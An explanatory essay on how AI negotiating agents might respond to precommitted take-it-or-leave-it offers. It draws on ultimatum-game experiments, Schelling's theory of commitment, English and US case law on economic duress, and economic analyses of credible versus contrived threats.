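# How AI agents should treat take-it-or-leave-it offers from precommitted counterparts

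## What a precommitted take-it-or-leave-it offer is

A take-it-or-leave-it offer is one that the other side may accept or reject but not change. Many sellers who make such offers would still lower the price if the customer walked away. The offer is precommitted when the party making it has already taken a step that prevents it from changing its demand or penalizes it for doing so. AI agents, meaning programs that buy, sell or settle disputes for someone, can both make and receive such offers.

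Suppose a company sends an AI agent to buy a month of translation work. The work is worth 50 to the company and costs the provider 40, so any price between those figures leaves both better off. The provider's AI agent asks for 48 and shows that it cannot accept less, because the provider has locked its instructions and lets anyone inspect them. At 48, the provider gains 8 and the company gains 2. If the company's agent refuses, neither gains anything.

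The company and the provider are the principals, the people or organisations for whom the agents act. The surplus is the total gain that both sides make from a deal compared with no deal, here 10. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal, and its best alternative determines this value. With no other translator available, the company would pay up to 50. If a rival offered the same work for 47, the company would pay this provider at most 47, so the surplus would shrink to 7 and the company would reject the demand for 48. The demand is hard to answer only when accepting it still beats the alternative. With no rival, accepting 48 would leave the company 2 better off than no deal, and the agent's job is to get the company the best deal it can.

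### The ultimatum game

Economists call the simplest form of this situation the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests to the other, the responder, how to divide a sum of money (the "pie"). If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; otherwise, both receive nothing. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) write the pie as p and the shares as x for the proposer and y for the responder, with x + y = p. The responder's answer, δ, is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the players receive δx and δy. The translation deal is this game with p = 10 and y = 2.

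Backward reasoning starts from the last move, where a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive y because rejecting it yields zero. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. By this logic, the buyer's agent should take the 2, but it should also have taken 1 or 0.1, so a provider that knows it faces such an agent has no reason to demand only 8.

The game has other solutions, though. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. Suppose the pie is worth 10, the responder plans to accept 5 or more and refuse anything lower, and the proposer plans to offer exactly 5. The proposer would lose the deal by offering less and would give money away by offering more. The responder gets 5 and never has to carry out the refusal. The same reasoning applies to any other share, so every division of the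 pie can be an equilibrium, including those in which responders refuse low offers and proposers make fair ones.

Game theorists commonly object that the planned refusal in these equilibria isn't credible, because a responder interested only in money would want to accept a low offer if one arrived. They therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Only equilibria in which the responder gets next to nothing pass this test.

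Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, doubted that this test predicts what players who learn by trial and error will do. In their game, proposers divide a pie of 40 units and must offer at least 1, which gives 40 equilibria of the kind just described, only one of them subgame-perfect. They simulated large populations of proposers and responders in which strategies that earned more became more common. When the populations started with an even mix of all strategies, proposers settled on offering 9 units. Very low offers became rare because many responders refused them. Once such offers were rare, refusing them barely reduced a responder's earnings, so enough responders kept refusing low offers that making them stayed unprofitable.

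When Gale and colleagues added random errors, offers of 7 or 9 persisted as long as responders erred at least as often as proposers. When responders erred much less often than proposers, the offer fell towards 1. Even 9 is far less than half of the 40 units, so the model explains how refusal can persist but doesn't predict fair offers.

People refuse offers far more often than backward reasoning predicts. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, in which pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the average offer across 21 pairs was 37% of the sum, and seven proposers offered an equal split. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered an equal split, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

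Later work suggests that the pattern is robust. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the pie on average and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% among a group in Peru to 51% among a group in Japan. Larger pies led to fewer refusals and slightly lower offers. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest pie in the data and the largest, which was worth 17.6% of a country's annual income per head.

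How often people accept low offers matters more here than the average. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a LessWrong article, reproduces one set of acceptance rates for splitting $10 and calculates the proposer's expected earnings from each offer.

| Offer to the responder | Share of responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
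| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A provider that demanded 8 of 10 from people like these would earn less than half of what it would earn by offering an equal split. Güth and Kocher similarly conclude from the wider literature that, given how often people refuse, the most profitable offer is between 40% and 50%.

CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, part of an economics textbook, explains why a responder might refuse money by modeling one who gets satisfaction from punishing a breach of an equal-split norm. With $100 to divide, refusing an offer of y below 50 gives this responder a satisfaction of R(50 − y), where R measures how much the norm matters to them. They refuse when y is smaller than this satisfaction, so the lowest offer they accept is 50R/(1 + R), which is $25 at R = 1 and $40 at R = 4.

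In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) attribute refusal to anger at getting less than expected. In one of their games, the first player can either settle for 7 and leave the second player 13, or grab. If the first player grabs, the second player chooses between a split of 17 to 3 and nothing for either of them. A second player who expected 13 and can now get at most 3 may well prefer nothing. A message threatening refusal can strengthen that expectation, and such threats deterred grabbing in their experiment.

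Either motive makes the "empty" refusal a real one. An AI agent may have neither, in which case its willingness to refuse has to come from training or its principal's instructions.

The equal split is also partly an artefact of the laboratory, where players divide money they did not earn. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and offered about a third of the money. A provider that has trained translators and built a service has a better claim to more than half the surplus than a student who drew the proposer's role by lot. The human results are therefore good evidence that people refuse lopsided offers, but weak evidence about which split is fair in a given market.

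### How weakness becomes strength

The rules of an ultimatum experiment stop the proposer from improving the offer, but a real seller has to find its own way to rule out concessions. Schelling (1956) explained the advantage of doing so in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Within the range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal, each side knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal, so the price stays unsettled until one side settles it by visibly losing the ability to give way.

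In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying somewhat more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $16,000 still leaves the buyer a gain of $4,000, but at $17,000 the forfeit would turn a $3,000 gain into a $2,000 loss. The buyer now has no reason to go above $16,000, so the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale.

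The same buyer could also commit by acting for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, or by declaring the limit so publicly that paying more would ruin their standing as a bargainer. In Schelling's account, trade union officials do something similar when they stir up the members before wage talks until the officials could not sign for less even if they wanted to. These commitments work only if the other side sees and understands them, so a secret one gives up flexibility for nothing. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible figures, neither gets a deal.

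In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) extended the idea of commitment to any manoeuvre that removes the option of giving way, passes the decision to someone with other incentives, or increases the penalty for giving way. A driver going too fast to stop has removed the option. Someone who hands their claim to an insurance company has passed the decision to a party with a reputation for firmness to protect. A penalty that is too small doesn't bind the person who faces it, because the other side can see that giving way would still be that person's better option.

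Each of these devices has a machine counterpart. The buyer without authority corresponds to an agent with a fixed mandate. The provider instructs its agent to sell at 48 or above and gives it no power to go lower. Schelling's version worked because the directors could not meet, but a company can usually rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds. A mandate therefore binds only if the company has also made itself unreachable or given up the power to change the figure before the deadline.

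Published code is the closest equivalent to a staked reputation. If a provider publishes the program that sets its prices and runs it with every customer, other customers can see any exception and will ask for the same. Schelling noted that this kind of commitment requires both the opening demand and the final price to be public, and published code by itself makes only the opening demand public. Unlike a human reputation, though, the code lets a counterpart work out the program's answer to any counteroffer before making one. Yudkowsky discusses a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9 out of $10. However, reading the code proves little if the provider can quietly run another version or a manager can override it.

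The posted penalty becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) that holds money and releases it by fixed rules. Suppose the provider locks up a deposit that it loses if it sells below 48. With a deposit of 5, the buyer's agent can offer 46, because the provider would gain 6 on the sale and lose 5, for a net gain of 1. A deposit of 8 removes the provider's reason to accept such offers, because it would gain less than 8 at any price below 48.

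It also matters who gets the lost deposit. Schelling pointed out that the house seller could visit the third party to the bet, offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The same approach could work on any contract that pays the deposit to a person, but not on one that destroys the money.

Even then, the contract can react only to what it records. Schelling observed that unions and employers get around a fixed wage figure by trading fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. The buyer's agent could similarly accept 48 and ask for an extra week of work. Software makes firm commitments easy to produce, but any way around a commitment weakens it.

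### Four offers that look alike

The buyer's agent sees only a demand for 48 and some reason why 48 is final. At least four different situations could have produced that message.

The offer may be a bluff. In that case, nothing binds the provider, the claim about locked instructions is false, and the provider would accept 45 if the buyer's agent held out. An agent that knows the offer is a bluff should make a counteroffer, so the only difficulty is finding out whether it is one.

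The offer may be a posted price. The provider charges everyone 48, set that price before this company came along, and won't lower it because every other customer would want the same cut. It doesn't know that the work is worth 50 to this company, and another customer may value it at 70. If the company refuses, the provider loses the sale but keeps the price at 48, unless many other customers refuse too.

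The provider may also be unable to offer a better price. The work may cost it 48, which would make the surplus 2 rather than 10, with all of it going to the company. Or a regulator may set the tariff. In either case, an agent that refuses because 2 out of 10 is unfair punishes a provider that is not taking anything from it.

Or perhaps the provider could have sold at 45 for a good profit, but worked out that the company would pay up to 50 and bound itself to 48 because it expected the buyer's agent to give in. The provider made this commitment to extract more, and it is the only one of the four that depends on how the provider expects this buyer to respond. If the provider had expected a refusal, it would have had no reason to bind itself. An agent known to refuse such demands might therefore never receive them, though its reputation would not lower a provider's true costs.

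People seem to draw this distinction without any theory. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refuse identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. According to Yudkowsky, responders accept $2 out of $10 far more often when they know that the experimenter capped offers at $2. Eric van Damme notes in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) that people more readily accept a 9 to 1 split if it came about by chance or if the rules forced it on the proposer. The money is the same in each case, so responders must be reacting to where the offer came from. Yudkowsky also distinguishes natural constraints from designed ones. He thinks it would be silly to turn down a field's harvest because the field yields an "unfair"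 amount of grain, but not necessarily silly to refuse a robot that somebody built to demand $9.

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter tells subjects what the proposer could have done. A purchasing agent lacks this advantage, because in a market the party making the demand controls most of that information. A provider that has committed itself in order to extract more gains by passing for one with high costs. Once the commitment is in place, both providers really would walk away from 47, since, as Schelling put it, commitments change the "true" reservation prices for all practical purposes. They differ in how they came to be in that position, and Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident.

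Delegation makes telling these offers apart even harder. In the example, the provider's agent truthfully reports that it cannot go below 48. The agent is bound by that limit, but the principal that wrote the mandate may have meant it as a posted price, a way of extracting more, or a bluff to be dropped an hour before the deadline. Checking the agent's honesty, or even its code, does not show which, because the principal chose the limit. A related problem arises in law when separating acceptable commercial pressure from unacceptable pressure. The buyer's best answer depends on which of the four kinds of offer it has received, so the rest of the inquiry depends on telling them apart.

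## When the law treats commercial pressure as duress

Almost every contract involves some pressure, because each side can refuse to deal unless it gets terms it likes. Courts normally ignore that pressure, except in cases of duress, where one side obtained the contract by improper pressure. Duress makes the contract voidable, which means it stands until the other side chooses to cancel it, a step called rescission.

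### The American and English tests

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Under section 175, a party can cancel a contract if it agreed because of "an improper threat by the other party that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative".

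Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) illustrates the last part with a supplier that holds back goods until the buyer pays more than the contract price. If the buyer could get identical goods from someone else, there is no duress. The court separately asks whether the threat induced the agreement, and it judges this by the threat's effect on the particular person, however timid.

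Section 176 defines an improper threat in two parts. The first part covers threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), to have someone prosecuted, to sue in bad faith, or to break the duty of good faith under an existing contract. These threats are improper whatever terms they produce. The second part, section 176(2), applies only if the resulting exchange is unfair. A threat is then improper if the threatened act "would harm the recipient and would not significantly benefit the party making ...", if earlier unfair dealing by that party made the threat much more effective, or if the threatened act is some other use of power for illegitimate ends.

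In one of the Restatement's illustrations of earlier unfair dealing, a regular seller misleads a buyer into expecting the usual price. The buyer puts off looking elsewhere until it is too late, and the seller then demands far more.

The words about benefit apply only if a court first finds the exchange unfair. The translation provider that bound itself to 48 in order to extract more does gain nothing if the company refuses, but 48 is merely a high price, still below what the work is worth to the company. The company also has a reasonable alternative, since it can do without the translation and be no worse off than before the provider came along.

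English courts find economic duress only if one party applied illegitimate pressure, the pressure caused the other party to agree, and that party had no reasonable alternative to giving in. Lord Burrows set out these requirements in the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), usually shortened to *Times Travel*, which is now the leading case. Until the 1970s, English judges recognised duress only where someone threatened a person or their goods.

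In the High Court's *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH* (2026), Judge Bird explained that causation depends on what actually led the party to give in, while whether it had an alternative depends on what a reasonable person would have seen. An agent that accepts a bad offer because it overlooked an obvious rival supplier would therefore fail the English test for duress, even if its principal felt trapped.

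Most disputes are about whether the pressure was illegitimate. A threat to do something unlawful, such as breaking a contract, is much easier to condemn than a threat to do something lawful. A seller who says "48 or nothing" is threatening something lawful, because nobody has to sell to a stranger. In rare cases such a threat does count as duress, which English lawyers call "lawful act duress".

### An ultimatum the court let stand

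Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost only tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying there direct from the UK. The airline could end its contract with Times Travel on a month's notice. By 2012, several agents were claiming that the airline owed them commission, and some had sued.

On 14 September 2012 the airline gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered them new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. At a meeting on 24 September the airline produced a new contract that it had already signed. Times Travel could have its tickets back if it gave up all claims to past commission, or it could lose the airline's business when the old contract ran out. Earlier that month, the airline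 had refused to let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away to read and show to a lawyer.

Times Travel signed the new contract, then sued in 2014 to cancel it and recover its commission, the largest part of which was about £1.2 million before interest. The airline accepted that its pressure had caused the agreement and that Times Travel had no reasonable alternative, so the only dispute was whether that pressure was legitimate. The old contract had allowed the airline to give notice and to cut the allocation.

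The trial judge let Times Travel cancel the agreement. He also found that the airline owed most of the commission but genuinely believed it didn't. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because of that belief, and all five judges of the UK Supreme Court agreed that Times Travel should lose.

They reasoned that a court can't condemn a lawful threat for the threatened act alone, since the person making the threat has every right to carry it out. The court therefore examines what that person demands. Lord Burrows compared this to blackmail. Someone may be free to tell a newspaper a true story about a neighbour, yet commit a crime by asking for money to keep quiet. Lord Atkin said in a 1937 case that a blackmailer has to justify "not the threat, but the demand of money". Lord Hodge, who wrote for the majority, agreed, but added that a court judging the demand also considers how the stronger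 party behaved and what position the other side was in.

In ordinary trade, self-interest is enough to justify a demand. Lord Burrows gave the example of a supplier that won't deliver unless the customer pays a certain sum. This isn't duress, even if the supplier doesn't believe it is entitled to the sum, because neither party is entitled to anything until they have a contract.

Counsel for Times Travel had asked the court to weigh a range of factors case by case. Both judgments rejected this, and both refused to apply a general principle of good faith. English law has never had such a principle for making contracts. It has developed separate rules against particular kinds of unfairness, such as fraud or taking advantage of someone who is ill or confused. Lord Burrows thought a test of "commercially unacceptable" behaviour would leave companies unsure which of their contracts would stand.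 Lord Hodge added that controlling monopolies is Parliament's job, so a sole supplier may impose harsh terms or refuse to deal at all.

Lord Hodge expected courts in Canada and the United States, where contract law includes a general duty of good faith, to be more open to claims like this one. But the duty listed in section 176 arises under a contract the parties already have. It would help a customer threatened by its existing supplier, but not a company asking a new provider for a price.

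### If the airline had known it owed the money

The judges disagreed about how the law would have treated the airline if it had known that it owed the commission, though they didn't have to decide that question. Much of the argument was about the Court of Appeal's decision in *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd* (1993). Gallaher, the only English distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves took it before anyone could move it. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN bore the risk. It demanded the £17,000 price and threatened to stop giving CTN credit on future orders. CTN paid, sued to get the money back, and lost.

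Lord Justice Steyn gave three reasons for finding no duress: Gallaher's monopoly didn't turn its pressure into duress, Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason or none, and it honestly thought CTN owed the money. He called the last reason critically important. Sir Donald Nicholls, another of the judges, was uneasy that Gallaher could keep the money even though CTN turned out not to owe it.

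Lord Burrows based his test on that honest belief. He considered a demand to drop a claim illegitimate if the party making it has deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability, has no defence to the claim, and doesn't genuinely believe it has one. Under this test, the airline would have lost if it had known it owed the commission. He would also have let CTN recover its £17,000 if Gallaher had known that CTN didn't owe the money.

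Lord Hodge and the other three judges thought such dishonesty would not have been enough in either case. The stronger party would also have had to use reprehensible means to put the other in its weak position. Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between demanding a waiver and demanding a high price for a new contract. With either demand, a company uses its bargaining power to get something it has no right to, and everyone agreed the high price is lawful. He also doubted that Lord Burrows's test would be much use in practice, because companies often press claims on uncertain legal advice and the other side would have to prove what the company really believed.

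Lord Burrows replied that an existing legal right gives the court something definite to judge conduct against. A company that owes money can be dishonest about whether it believes it has a defence, but two strangers negotiating a price have no comparable fact to be dishonest about. He added that "reprehensible" is a vague standard for conduct that is by definition lawful.

He seems right on that last point. His test would also catch a company that knowingly withholds what it owes and charges the other side to continue doing business, which is hard to defend as ordinary bargaining. But the judges preferred Lord Hodge's version by four to one, so that version is the law. The disagreement matters little for an agent negotiating a first purchase, because both judges would let a seller name any price and refuse to change it.

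### Ultimatums that were duress

In the case of *The Cenk K* (2012), a take-it-or-leave-it offer amounted to duress. The charterers had hired a ship to carry scrap metal to China, where their buyers had fixed a shipping date. The owners broke the contract by giving the ship to someone else, but promised to find a substitute and compensate the charterers in full. The charterers relied on this promise and didn't look for another ship.

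The substitute was available only later, and the Chinese buyers would accept the delay only at a lower price. The owners offered a freight discount far smaller than this loss. The charterers accepted it but kept their right to sue for the rest. Later that day, the owners said they would supply the substitute only if the charterers gave up every claim, take it or leave it. By then the charterers had no time to find another vessel, so they agreed under protest.

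The owners argued that they had never bound themselves to provide this particular ship, so they could lawfully refuse to provide it, and that they were only using market forces as anyone may. Mr Justice Cooke accepted that they were not threatening a new breach, but upheld the arbitrators' finding of duress. Building Law Monthly's *Economic Duress and Illegitimate Pressure* reports that he held that lawful conduct can be illegitimate pressure, though rarely in commerce, and that a past unlawful act can count as well as a threatened one. He reasoned that it would be odd if a threat to break a contract could be duress but an actual breach could not, when the party in breach had then driven its victim into a corner.

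*Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others* (2010) involved worse behaviour. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda and some other places, had to decide whether a settlement bound the liquidators of Akai Holdings, an electronics group that had collapsed with debts exceeding its assets by over US$1 billion. The liquidators had almost no money to investigate what had happened. They could raise about HK$46.6 million by selling the company's stock exchange listing, but only before 31 December 2002 and only with the approval of three quarters of the shares voted at a shareholders' meeting.

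James Ting, Akai's former chief executive, controlled 5.2% of the shares, enough to block the sale at that meeting. He had a legal duty to help the liquidators and had avoided it for two years. When the chairman of the meeting rejected his companies' voting papers, Ting had someone forge his signature on new ones, and later arranged a false affidavit saying the signatures were genuine. The liquidators asked a court to disallow the votes, but one judge after another dropped out. On 30 December, a day before the deadline, the liquidators promised never to sue Ting or investigate claims against him, and he withdrew his opposition.

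The Privy Council held that the liquidators could cancel that promise. Nobody would have needed a settlement if Ting had done his duty instead of using forgery to oppose the sale for selfish reasons. In return for his release, he gave the liquidators only what he should have given them from the start.

A New Zealand case, *Dold v Murphy* (2020), also involved a small shareholder who held up a sale. Murphy owned 6.2% of a tourism company, and two partners owned the rest. When a buyer offered AUD 112 million, far more than they had expected, Murphy refused to sell unless each partner paid him an extra AUD 2 million. They agreed, and one of them later sued to recover his payment. The New Zealand Court of Appeal considered Murphy opportunistic but found no duress. The UK Supreme Court later noted that the partners could have turned down the buyer's offer and kept their company. Murphy used his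 position as ruthlessly as Ting had, but he hadn't lied to anyone, and he was selling his own shares.

A threat to break an existing contract is simpler. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), Kafco, a small importer of basketware, had won an order from the retail chain Woolworths and hired Atlas to deliver the goods at £1.10 a carton. Atlas had misjudged how many cartons would fit in a load, so it sent a driver with an empty trailer and a new agreement that set a minimum of £440 a load. If Kafco didn't sign, the driver would leave without the goods. Kafco depended on the Woolworths order and couldn't find another carrier in time, so it signed, then refused to pay the extra. The court held that Kafco had signed under duress.

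The same thing can happen when the market moves after a deal. Mondaq's *Kolmar Group AG v Traxpo Enterprises Pvt Ltd* describes a methanol seller that had already agreed a price when the market rose sharply. The seller then made a take-it-or-leave-it proposal that the buyer either pay more or receive less than the agreed quantity and face a large bill for unused space on the ship. The court again found duress. American courts have also found duress by sellers already under contract, as New York's highest court did in *Austin v Loral* (1971).

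### What separates the cases

| Case | What the party under pressure already had a right to | What the other party had done | Duress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas Express* | Delivery at the agreed price | Threatened to break the contract | Yes |
| *The Cenk K* | Compensation for the lost ship | Broke the contract, then gave false assurances until time ran out | Yes |
| *Borrelli* | Ting's help, and possible claims against him | Withheld help, used forgery and false evidence | Yes |
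| *Times Travel* | Unpaid commission | Failed to pay it, in the honest belief that it wasn't due, then lawfully cut the ticket supply | No |
| *CTN* | Not to pay for the stolen cigarettes | Demanded payment by honest mistake | No |
| *Dold* | Nothing from Murphy | Held out for more money | No |

In *The Cenk K* and *Borrelli*, the party under pressure had an existing right, and the other party had already wronged it and later exploited a weakness that this wrong had helped create. None of this was true in *Dold*. In *Atlas Express*, an existing right and a threat to violate it were enough for duress, because the threat itself was unlawful.

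*Times Travel* is awkward because it seemed to have all the elements of duress. The agent had a right to commission, the airline had broken its contract by not paying, and the airline then deliberately made the agent more desperate. Lord Burrows thought this conduct seemed to fit the category of duress Lord Hodge had described, and that only the airline's honest belief kept it from being duress. Lord Hodge saw a difference because the airline had used powers the contract gave it and hadn't deceived anyone.

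The boundary is therefore clearer for some tactics than for others. Lies and threatened breaches of contract count heavily against the party that uses them, while openly using a contractual power probably doesn't, even when the purpose is to hurt the other side. After *Borrelli*, Carmine Conte complained in *The Continued Obscurity of Economic Duress* that appeal courts keep painting "fuzzy outlines" in this area. *Times Travel* came later, but the disagreement between Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows in that case hardly settled the matter.

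Great need on one side doesn't change the result either, with a few exceptions. The UK Supreme Court mentioned an old case in which a tug captain demanded an extortionate fee to rescue a ship in an emergency. The court that heard that case cut the fee drastically, even though the tug hadn't caused the danger, but that outcome may depend on special rules for salvage.

For the translation provider, this means that "48, take it or leave it" is lawful in England whatever the reason for the limit. A court would treat the provider the same way whether it had high costs, had a posted price or had bound itself in order to squeeze this customer. The origin of the limit matters a great deal to people in ultimatum experiments, but none of these decisions depended on whether the party making the demand had bound itself. A false claim that the provider's instructions are locked could, however, be misrepresentation,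 which is a separate ground for cancelling a contract.

The answer changes if the company already has a contract at 45. Suppose the provider's software announces, the day before a product launch, that it will release the finished translation only for 60. This situation resembles *Atlas Express*. If the company can't replace the work in time, it can pay under protest and later try to recover the extra 15. Even if nobody can now change the software, that should not help the provider, because it had no right to commit itself to breaking its contract.

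In a harder case between these two, the provider has no contract but assures the company's agent that 45 will still be available next week. The agent turns away a rival offering 47, and the provider then demands 49. In the United States, the company could argue that the provider's earlier unfair dealing made the threat effective, as in the Restatement's illustration. It would still have to show that 49 is unfair for work it values at 50, and that it couldn't do without the work. In England, it could cite the false assurances in *The Cenk K*, but there the owners had also broken a contract, and the charterers gave up a claim worth money. The company would probably have to pay 49 or walk away. Its agent would have done better to get a binding offer at 45 before turning the rival away.

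### Proving it afterwards

Courts since *Times Travel* have kept to its narrow approach. In 2023, the Supreme Court considered Ukraine's argument that Russia had pressured it into issuing US$3 billion of bonds. Although a whole country's economy was at stake, the court judged the pressure by the kind of threat rather than by how much harm it did. Linklaters' *Ukraine’s defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial* reports that the court held Russia's alleged trade restrictions were not illegitimate pressure, because sanctions and embargoes are a normal part of how states deal with each other. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the court sent the part of the defence about alleged threats of military force to trial.

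In the 2026 *GB Europe* decision, the High Court rejected on the facts an argument that a lender had manufactured a borrower's vulnerability. RMH had borrowed about €2.5 million to provide working capital for a German steelworks and didn't repay it on time. It argued that the lender had wrongly declared a default on an earlier loan to the steelworks' previous owner, and had held on to its security so that nobody else would lend. The court found that the default was real, that the previous owner had caused most of the delay over the security, and that RMH had created the urgency itself. Other finance had probably been available. RMH had also paid for 11 months, asked for more time, and made no complaint of pressure until March 2024, more than a year after it signed.

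The case is a weak test of the law, because RMH had missed the deadline for witness statements and could call no witnesses. But RMH would have had the burden of proof anyway. In *Al-Subaihi v Al-Sanea* (2021), the claimants had applied some pressure, but Trowers & Hamlins report that the court gave significant weight to the defendant's messages from the time, which did little to support his story. Lord Burrows made one concession on proof in *Times Travel*, saying that the more unreasonable a party's claimed belief in its own rights, the more evidence a court will want before accepting that the belief was genuine.

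A party that delays and carries on with the contract after the pressure has lifted may also lose the right to cancel it. The Akai liquidators waited more than three years before challenging their settlement and still won. But they had only recently found evidence that Ting had taken large sums from the company, and they had done nothing to make him think they accepted the deal.

An AI agent may be better able than a human buyer to keep the necessary record, because it can log each alternative it checks and when the deadline leaves no time to check more. If it gives in to a demand it thinks is improper, it should object in writing as it accepts, as the charterers did in *The Cenk K*, and tell its principal straight away. Otherwise the principal may keep paying under a contract it could have cancelled.

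## Credible threats and contrived threats

A buyer that pays under protest hopes to get the money back later. A seller that expects this gains nothing from the higher price, so it may refuse to deliver, which could hurt the buyer more than paying would. Legal scholars therefore disagree about when undoing a deal made under pressure helps the party that gave in.

*The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) argues that courts should enforce the deal whenever the threat was credible, meaning that its maker would have carried it out if the other side had refused. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) instead proposes testing whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody could have made the threat. If it would have, Elhauge calls the threat an uncontrived warning and argues that the deal should stand. Otherwise,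 he considers the threat contrived and argues that the party that gave in should be able to escape the deal.

Both tests deal mainly with changes to an existing contract. An AI agent could use either to decide whether to keep a promise it made under pressure, even if nobody goes to court.

### When giving in is better than a breach

Suppose a seller has agreed to deliver a machine for 100, and its costs then rise unexpectedly. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe this situation with five quantities:

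- v, the value of the machine to the buyer (150)
- p, the contract price (100)
- C, the seller's cost of delivering after the rise (130)
- D_S, what breaking the contract would cost the seller, mainly in damages (20)
- D_B, what the buyer would end up with after a breach, again mainly damages (20)

The seller's threat to break the contract is credible if it would lose more by delivering at the old price than by breaching (C − p > D_S). Here, the seller would lose 30 by delivering and only 20 by breaching, so it would rather break the contract.

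To deliver, the seller needs a price of at least C − D_S, or 110, where it loses the same 20 as it would by breaching. The buyer will pay at most v − D_B, or 130, which leaves it the 20 it would get after a breach. They can agree if the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum, that is, if v − C > D_B − D_S. Here 20 is more than 0, so they can agree on a new price between 110 and 130.

If they settle on 120, the buyer gains 30 and the seller loses 10. If courts refused to enforce the new price, the seller would break the contract. The buyer would then gain 20 and the seller would lose 20, so both would be 10 worse off than at 120. The buyer would prefer the machine at 100, but the seller will no longer deliver at that price.

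This is why Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reject the "reasonable alternative" part of the usual duress test. A buyer that could count on full compensation for a breach (v − p, or 50) would let the seller break the contract. Only a buyer with poor remedies gives in, so nearly every concession that reaches a court would count as duress under that test. Elhauge points out that this holds only when the buyer gets nothing in return for its concession. If the seller adds something, the buyer may have agreed because it liked the new deal.

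Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar illustrate their complaint with *Kelsey-Hayes v Galtaco* (1990). Galtaco had a three-year contract to supply brake parts to Kelsey-Hayes, which sold assembled brakes to carmakers. Galtaco was losing money and threatened to shut down unless Kelsey-Hayes paid 30% more. A month later it demanded another 30%. Kelsey-Hayes agreed both times but eventually refused to pay the increases. The court sided with Kelsey-Hayes, partly because late parts could have stopped a carmaker's production line. But the threat was almost certainly real. Galtaco's board had already decided to close the business, and the company did close after the contract ended. If Galtaco had known that a court wouldn't enforce the increases, it would probably have stopped deliveries and caused the harm that worried the court.

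A credible threat doesn't justify every price, though. A seller that really would break the contract at 100 may be bluffing when it says it needs 125. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest that courts could cap the new price near the seller's minimum, here 110, if they can work out what it is. The buyer can also move first and offer just enough that the seller does better by delivering than by breaching. If courts would enforce that offer, the seller can no longer credibly threaten to breach unless it gets more. Moving first would suit an agent that can estimate the seller's costs.

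If the cost had risen only to 115, the seller would lose 15 by delivering at 100 and 20 by breaching. Its threat would not be credible, and a buyer that knew this should refuse. But often only the seller knows its costs. Suppose the buyer knows only that the cost has risen to 130 with probability π, and that otherwise the seller would deliver at the old price. Offering 110 costs the buyer an extra 10 for certain. Refusing costs it 30 if the threat is real, because it gets 20 instead of 50. It should therefore offer the increase only if π is greater than 10/30, or one in three. The general condition is π > (C − p − D_S)/(v − p − D_B).

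Courts that check the seller's costs afterwards can improve on this. The buyer can agree at once and recover the extra money if the costs turn out not to have risen enough. A seller with low costs would foresee this and have no reason to make the demand. But courts make mistakes. If they overlook a genuine cost increase one time in five, an honest seller will need 12.5 extra rather than 10 to make up for the risk. Accepting a false claim of higher costs does more damage, because it encourages sellers with low costs to make the demand.

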